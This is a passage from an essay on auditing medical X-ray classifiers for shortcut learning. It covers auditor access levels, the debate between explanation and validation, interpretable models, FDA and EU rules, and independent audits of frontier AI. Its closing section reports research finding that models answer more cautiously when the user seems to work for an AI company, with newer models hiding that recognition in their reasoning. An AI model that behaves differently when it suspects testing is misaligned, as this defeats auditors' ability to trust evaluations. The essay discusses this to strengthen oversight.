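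The argument from shared shortcuts therefore supports requiring tests in which the suspected cue no longer accompanies the disease. Inspection is necessary only when nobody can name the cue, or when testers can neither edit it nor find cases where the cue and the disease occur separately. Even then, the available inspection tools may miss the cue.

### Access for outside auditors

External auditors can use only the access a developer gives them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. The table lists the paper's levels of access and the checks for shortcuts that each would allow.

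| Access | What the auditor gets | Checks for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Behavioural testing |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations | Some inspection, such as probes |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, run through an interface that prevents copying the weights | All inspection |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | All inspection |
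| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results | Comparing the sources of each label |

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that there are none. Their example is a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Testers could try many conversations without finding a difference and still miss one. Inspection could provide stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers, if no probe could tell from its activations whether the user was conservative or liberal.

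Using probes to rule out a shortcut is sound, because a model cannot use information it does not encode. But probes can seldom rule out shortcuts in X-ray models, because these models encode so much, including the hospital and the patient's sex and race. A weak probe may also miss information that a more flexible one would find.

A full understanding of a model's mechanism would give stronger guarantees. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that achieving this for large models was an open problem. It remains one, so a regulator cannot reasonably require guarantees that no developer knows how to provide.

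Casper and colleagues' criticisms of behavioural testing are more practical. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping some test cases secret, such as X-rays edited to carry markers the developer has never seen. Casper and colleagues also object that many counterfactual explanations fail to identify causes reliably. Badly edited X-rays have the same problem, but control edits remove much of it.

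Much of their remaining evidence concerns other dangers. Auditors with access to gradients can search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail. They can also train a language model further to check whether it has harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove. These are good reasons to give auditors of general-purpose models access to internals, but they do not show that every X-ray classifier needs an inspection for shortcuts.

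*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Black-box tests show how the system behaves, and the same test works on any kind of model. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. For finding shortcuts, the most valuable addition may be outside-the-box access, such as information about the training data. An auditor who knew that one hospital supplied all the X-rays of healthy patients would know, before inspecting any activations, to test whether the model relied on signs of the hospital.

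### The case for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They doubt that current methods can help doctors judge a prediction about an individual patient, and they recommend thorough internal and external validation instead. A more recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, similarly finds that explanations can be unstable, can misrepresent the model, and have not been tested enough in clinical practice.

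These criticisms apply mainly to explanations shown to doctors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, supports using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Hackstadt's 2026 opinion piece, *Beyond Explainability*, makes the same distinction, supporting the use of explanations to audit a whole model for shortcuts, but never to justify an individual prediction to a patient. Someone can therefore oppose using heat maps in individual patients' care and still want a developer to study thousands of them before release.

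Defenders of explanations also often focus on their use by doctors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit the criticisms of explanation methods and the place of these methods in guidelines and standards. Evidence that explanations help doctors would be a reason to include them in a product, but it would not show that they reveal shortcuts to auditors.

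A broader argument comes from medicine, where a treatment can work without anyone knowing why, and a convincing explanation can be wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. For decades, surgeons removed more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory suggested that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed otherwise.

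*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses a version of this argument that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. London proposed evaluating medical AI by the same standards as other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. On this view, accuracy matters more than explanation, and nobody needs to understand a model if a proper trial has shown its benefit.

Grote objects that trial results transfer less reliably for models than for drugs. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city if the equipment or patients differ. Grote cites an eye-screening model that had outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. This is a good reason not to generalise from one trial, but it does not favour inspection. Auditors would have discovered the lighting problem by testing the model at the hospital,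 not by studying its activations.

### Whether the test sites differ enough

Validation can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at one or more of the test sites. If a shortcut works at 80% of hospitals and testers choose three at random, the chance that it works at all three is 0.8³, or 51%. Testers would need 14 hospitals for a 95% chance of including one where it fails, and that hospital would also have to supply enough cases to make the failure visible.

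Deliberately choosing one suitable hospital would be much cheaper, but testers would need to know which shortcut they are looking for. Validation therefore requires some of the knowledge that its defenders hoped to do without, although testers can get that knowledge from the training data instead of by inspecting the model.

A randomised trial that measured patients' health would be stricter than a test of accuracy. A model that relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs finds patients whom doctors have already treated, so it should do little to improve anyone's health, and a large enough trial could show this. London's position is stronger if "validation" means such a trial. But these trials are slow and expensive, and they would expose patients to the fault before anyone discovered it.

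Grote also discusses a proposal by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, who base trust in a model on validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and the model's record in earlier use. Counterfactual tests would fit well under robustness. Grote objects that the conditions are too vague to apply. In particular, Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model could qualify by slightly improving on a very poor predecessor. A regulator would need to specify the tests and the results needed to pass them.

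### Interpretable models as an alternative

Grote prefers a third approach, building models that people can understand from the start. The simplest examples are decision trees and short formulas. Grote doubts that these can replace neural networks for difficult images, and so favours hybrids that restrict how a network reaches its answer.

One hybrid network estimates whether a lump on a mammogram is cancerous. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps in some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples of those edges. During training, its developers penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the image. The network compares each new image with the examples it learned and shows which regions it used. Radiologists who assessed the lumps had an AUC of 0.91, and the network had an AUC of about 0.84.

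This design should make it harder for the network to learn some shortcuts, such as a marker in the corner. It would do less to stop the network from using contrast or sharpness, which also affect the edges of a lump. Grote notes that the study does not compare the network with an unrestricted one, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. It is also unclear whether the design gives developers better control over the model or reduces doctors' mistakes.

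Hackstadt would put rigorous validation first and then prefer interpretable models, especially where they are about as accurate as the alternatives. Where they are less accurate, hospitals should be able to choose either kind. This is more reasonable than banning opaque models, since a less accurate model also harms patients. But an interpretable model still needs the same tests, because seeing which features it uses does not show whether those features will work at another hospital.

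Hackstadt presents Epic's first sepsis model as an example of opacity concealing circular reasoning. Disclosing the model's inputs could have achieved much of what Hackstadt wants from interpretability. Hospitals would have seen that the inputs included antibiotic orders, and could then have tested how well the model worked before doctors ordered antibiotics.

### A narrower requirement

These arguments support requiring evidence about shortcuts without requiring inspection in every case. Regulators could require a manufacturer to disclose where the cases for each label came from, list the cues that might predict the label, and show how the model performs when each cue is absent or points to the wrong answer. They could then demand an inspection if a result, such as an implausibly high AUC or a large drop in performance at one hospital, remained unexplained.

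This rule would still miss cues that nobody suspected. Requiring inspection for every model would catch some of them, but current tools miss many unknown cues and raise false alarms. A manufacturer could also meet a loosely worded requirement by submitting a few reassuring heat maps. If regulators do require inspection, they should also require evidence that the method can find a planted shortcut and does not report one in a model that has none.

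### What regulators ask for now

The most relevant advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

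The FDA emphasises external validation. It says test data should generally come from sites that did not supply development data, and manufacturers should explain why those data provide a robust test. It suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and that a mix of large academic and community hospitals may represent patients better. It also warns that AI devices may be unusually sensitive to "idiosyncratic patterns" in their training or test data.

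Other recommendations could help reveal shortcuts. Manufacturers should describe the patients and scanners in their data and the conditions under which staff collected it, then report results separately for important subgroups. A breakdown by scanner might expose a model that relies on the scanner. But three diverse hospitals may still treat a collapsed lung the same way, so the number of sites alone is weak evidence of whether a model relies on a shortcut that comes from treatment.

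The FDA does ask for information about internals. Manufacturers should describe the model's architecture, features and parameters in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. The agency wants this partly to identify limitations and sources of bias. However, a description of the design doesn't show what the trained model uses. Two networks built from the same instructions can learn different shortcuts, and a manufacturer could provide all these details without checking whether its network responds to a marker.

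In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also requested comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as "competency-based", which suggests an emphasis on what a system can do. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on product changes that manufacturers plan in advance. Retraining can introduce a new shortcut, so a good plan would include repeating the counterfactual tests after each update.

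The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. These requirements do not prescribe inspection, so a manufacturer could use either inspection or behavioural tests to show that a system is robust. Helping a hospital interpret an output also does not prove that the model reached it without a shortcut.

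These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, written before the law was published, places medical devices in the second group. Manufacturers of X-ray classifiers would therefore have until August 2028, a year longer than originally scheduled.

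### Auditors of frontier models

Outside auditors of the most advanced general-purpose models have had limited access. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, publicly known voluntary audits relied on black-box access and limited documentation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Auditors do not have these rights across the industry, and no standard yet defines a rigorous audit.

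Auditors would need more than access to a model's weights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He considers even a million documents useless if nobody can explain them. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make thorough audits difficult to staff.

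Close access can make auditors less independent. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine a model in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Chiodo worries that auditors who share an office and social events with the developer's staff will find it harder to criticise them. An interface for remote analysis would reduce this problem, but it would also separate auditors from the staff Chiodo says they need.

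Auditors also disagree with companies about who controls publication. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but would not let it remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo objects to giving companies any such power. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects that decisions about what to remove will be political and commercial. If an audit found that a model relied on a shortcut, the information a company could remove might include the training data that explain the fault, so auditors might be able to publish their conclusion but not the evidence for it.

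Internal access may become more important as models get better at recognising who is testing them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent identity of the user. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company, though the average effects were small. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer ones.

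The researchers found the effect with a counterfactual test, which did not require access to the model's internals. Auditors might need that access to discover what a model had recognised when its written reasoning gave no sign of it. Chiodo would also sample the model's behaviour when it does not appear to recognise that it is being tested. Steinhardt doubts that reviewing random conversations would be enough, because such reviews cannot reveal new problems before they occur.
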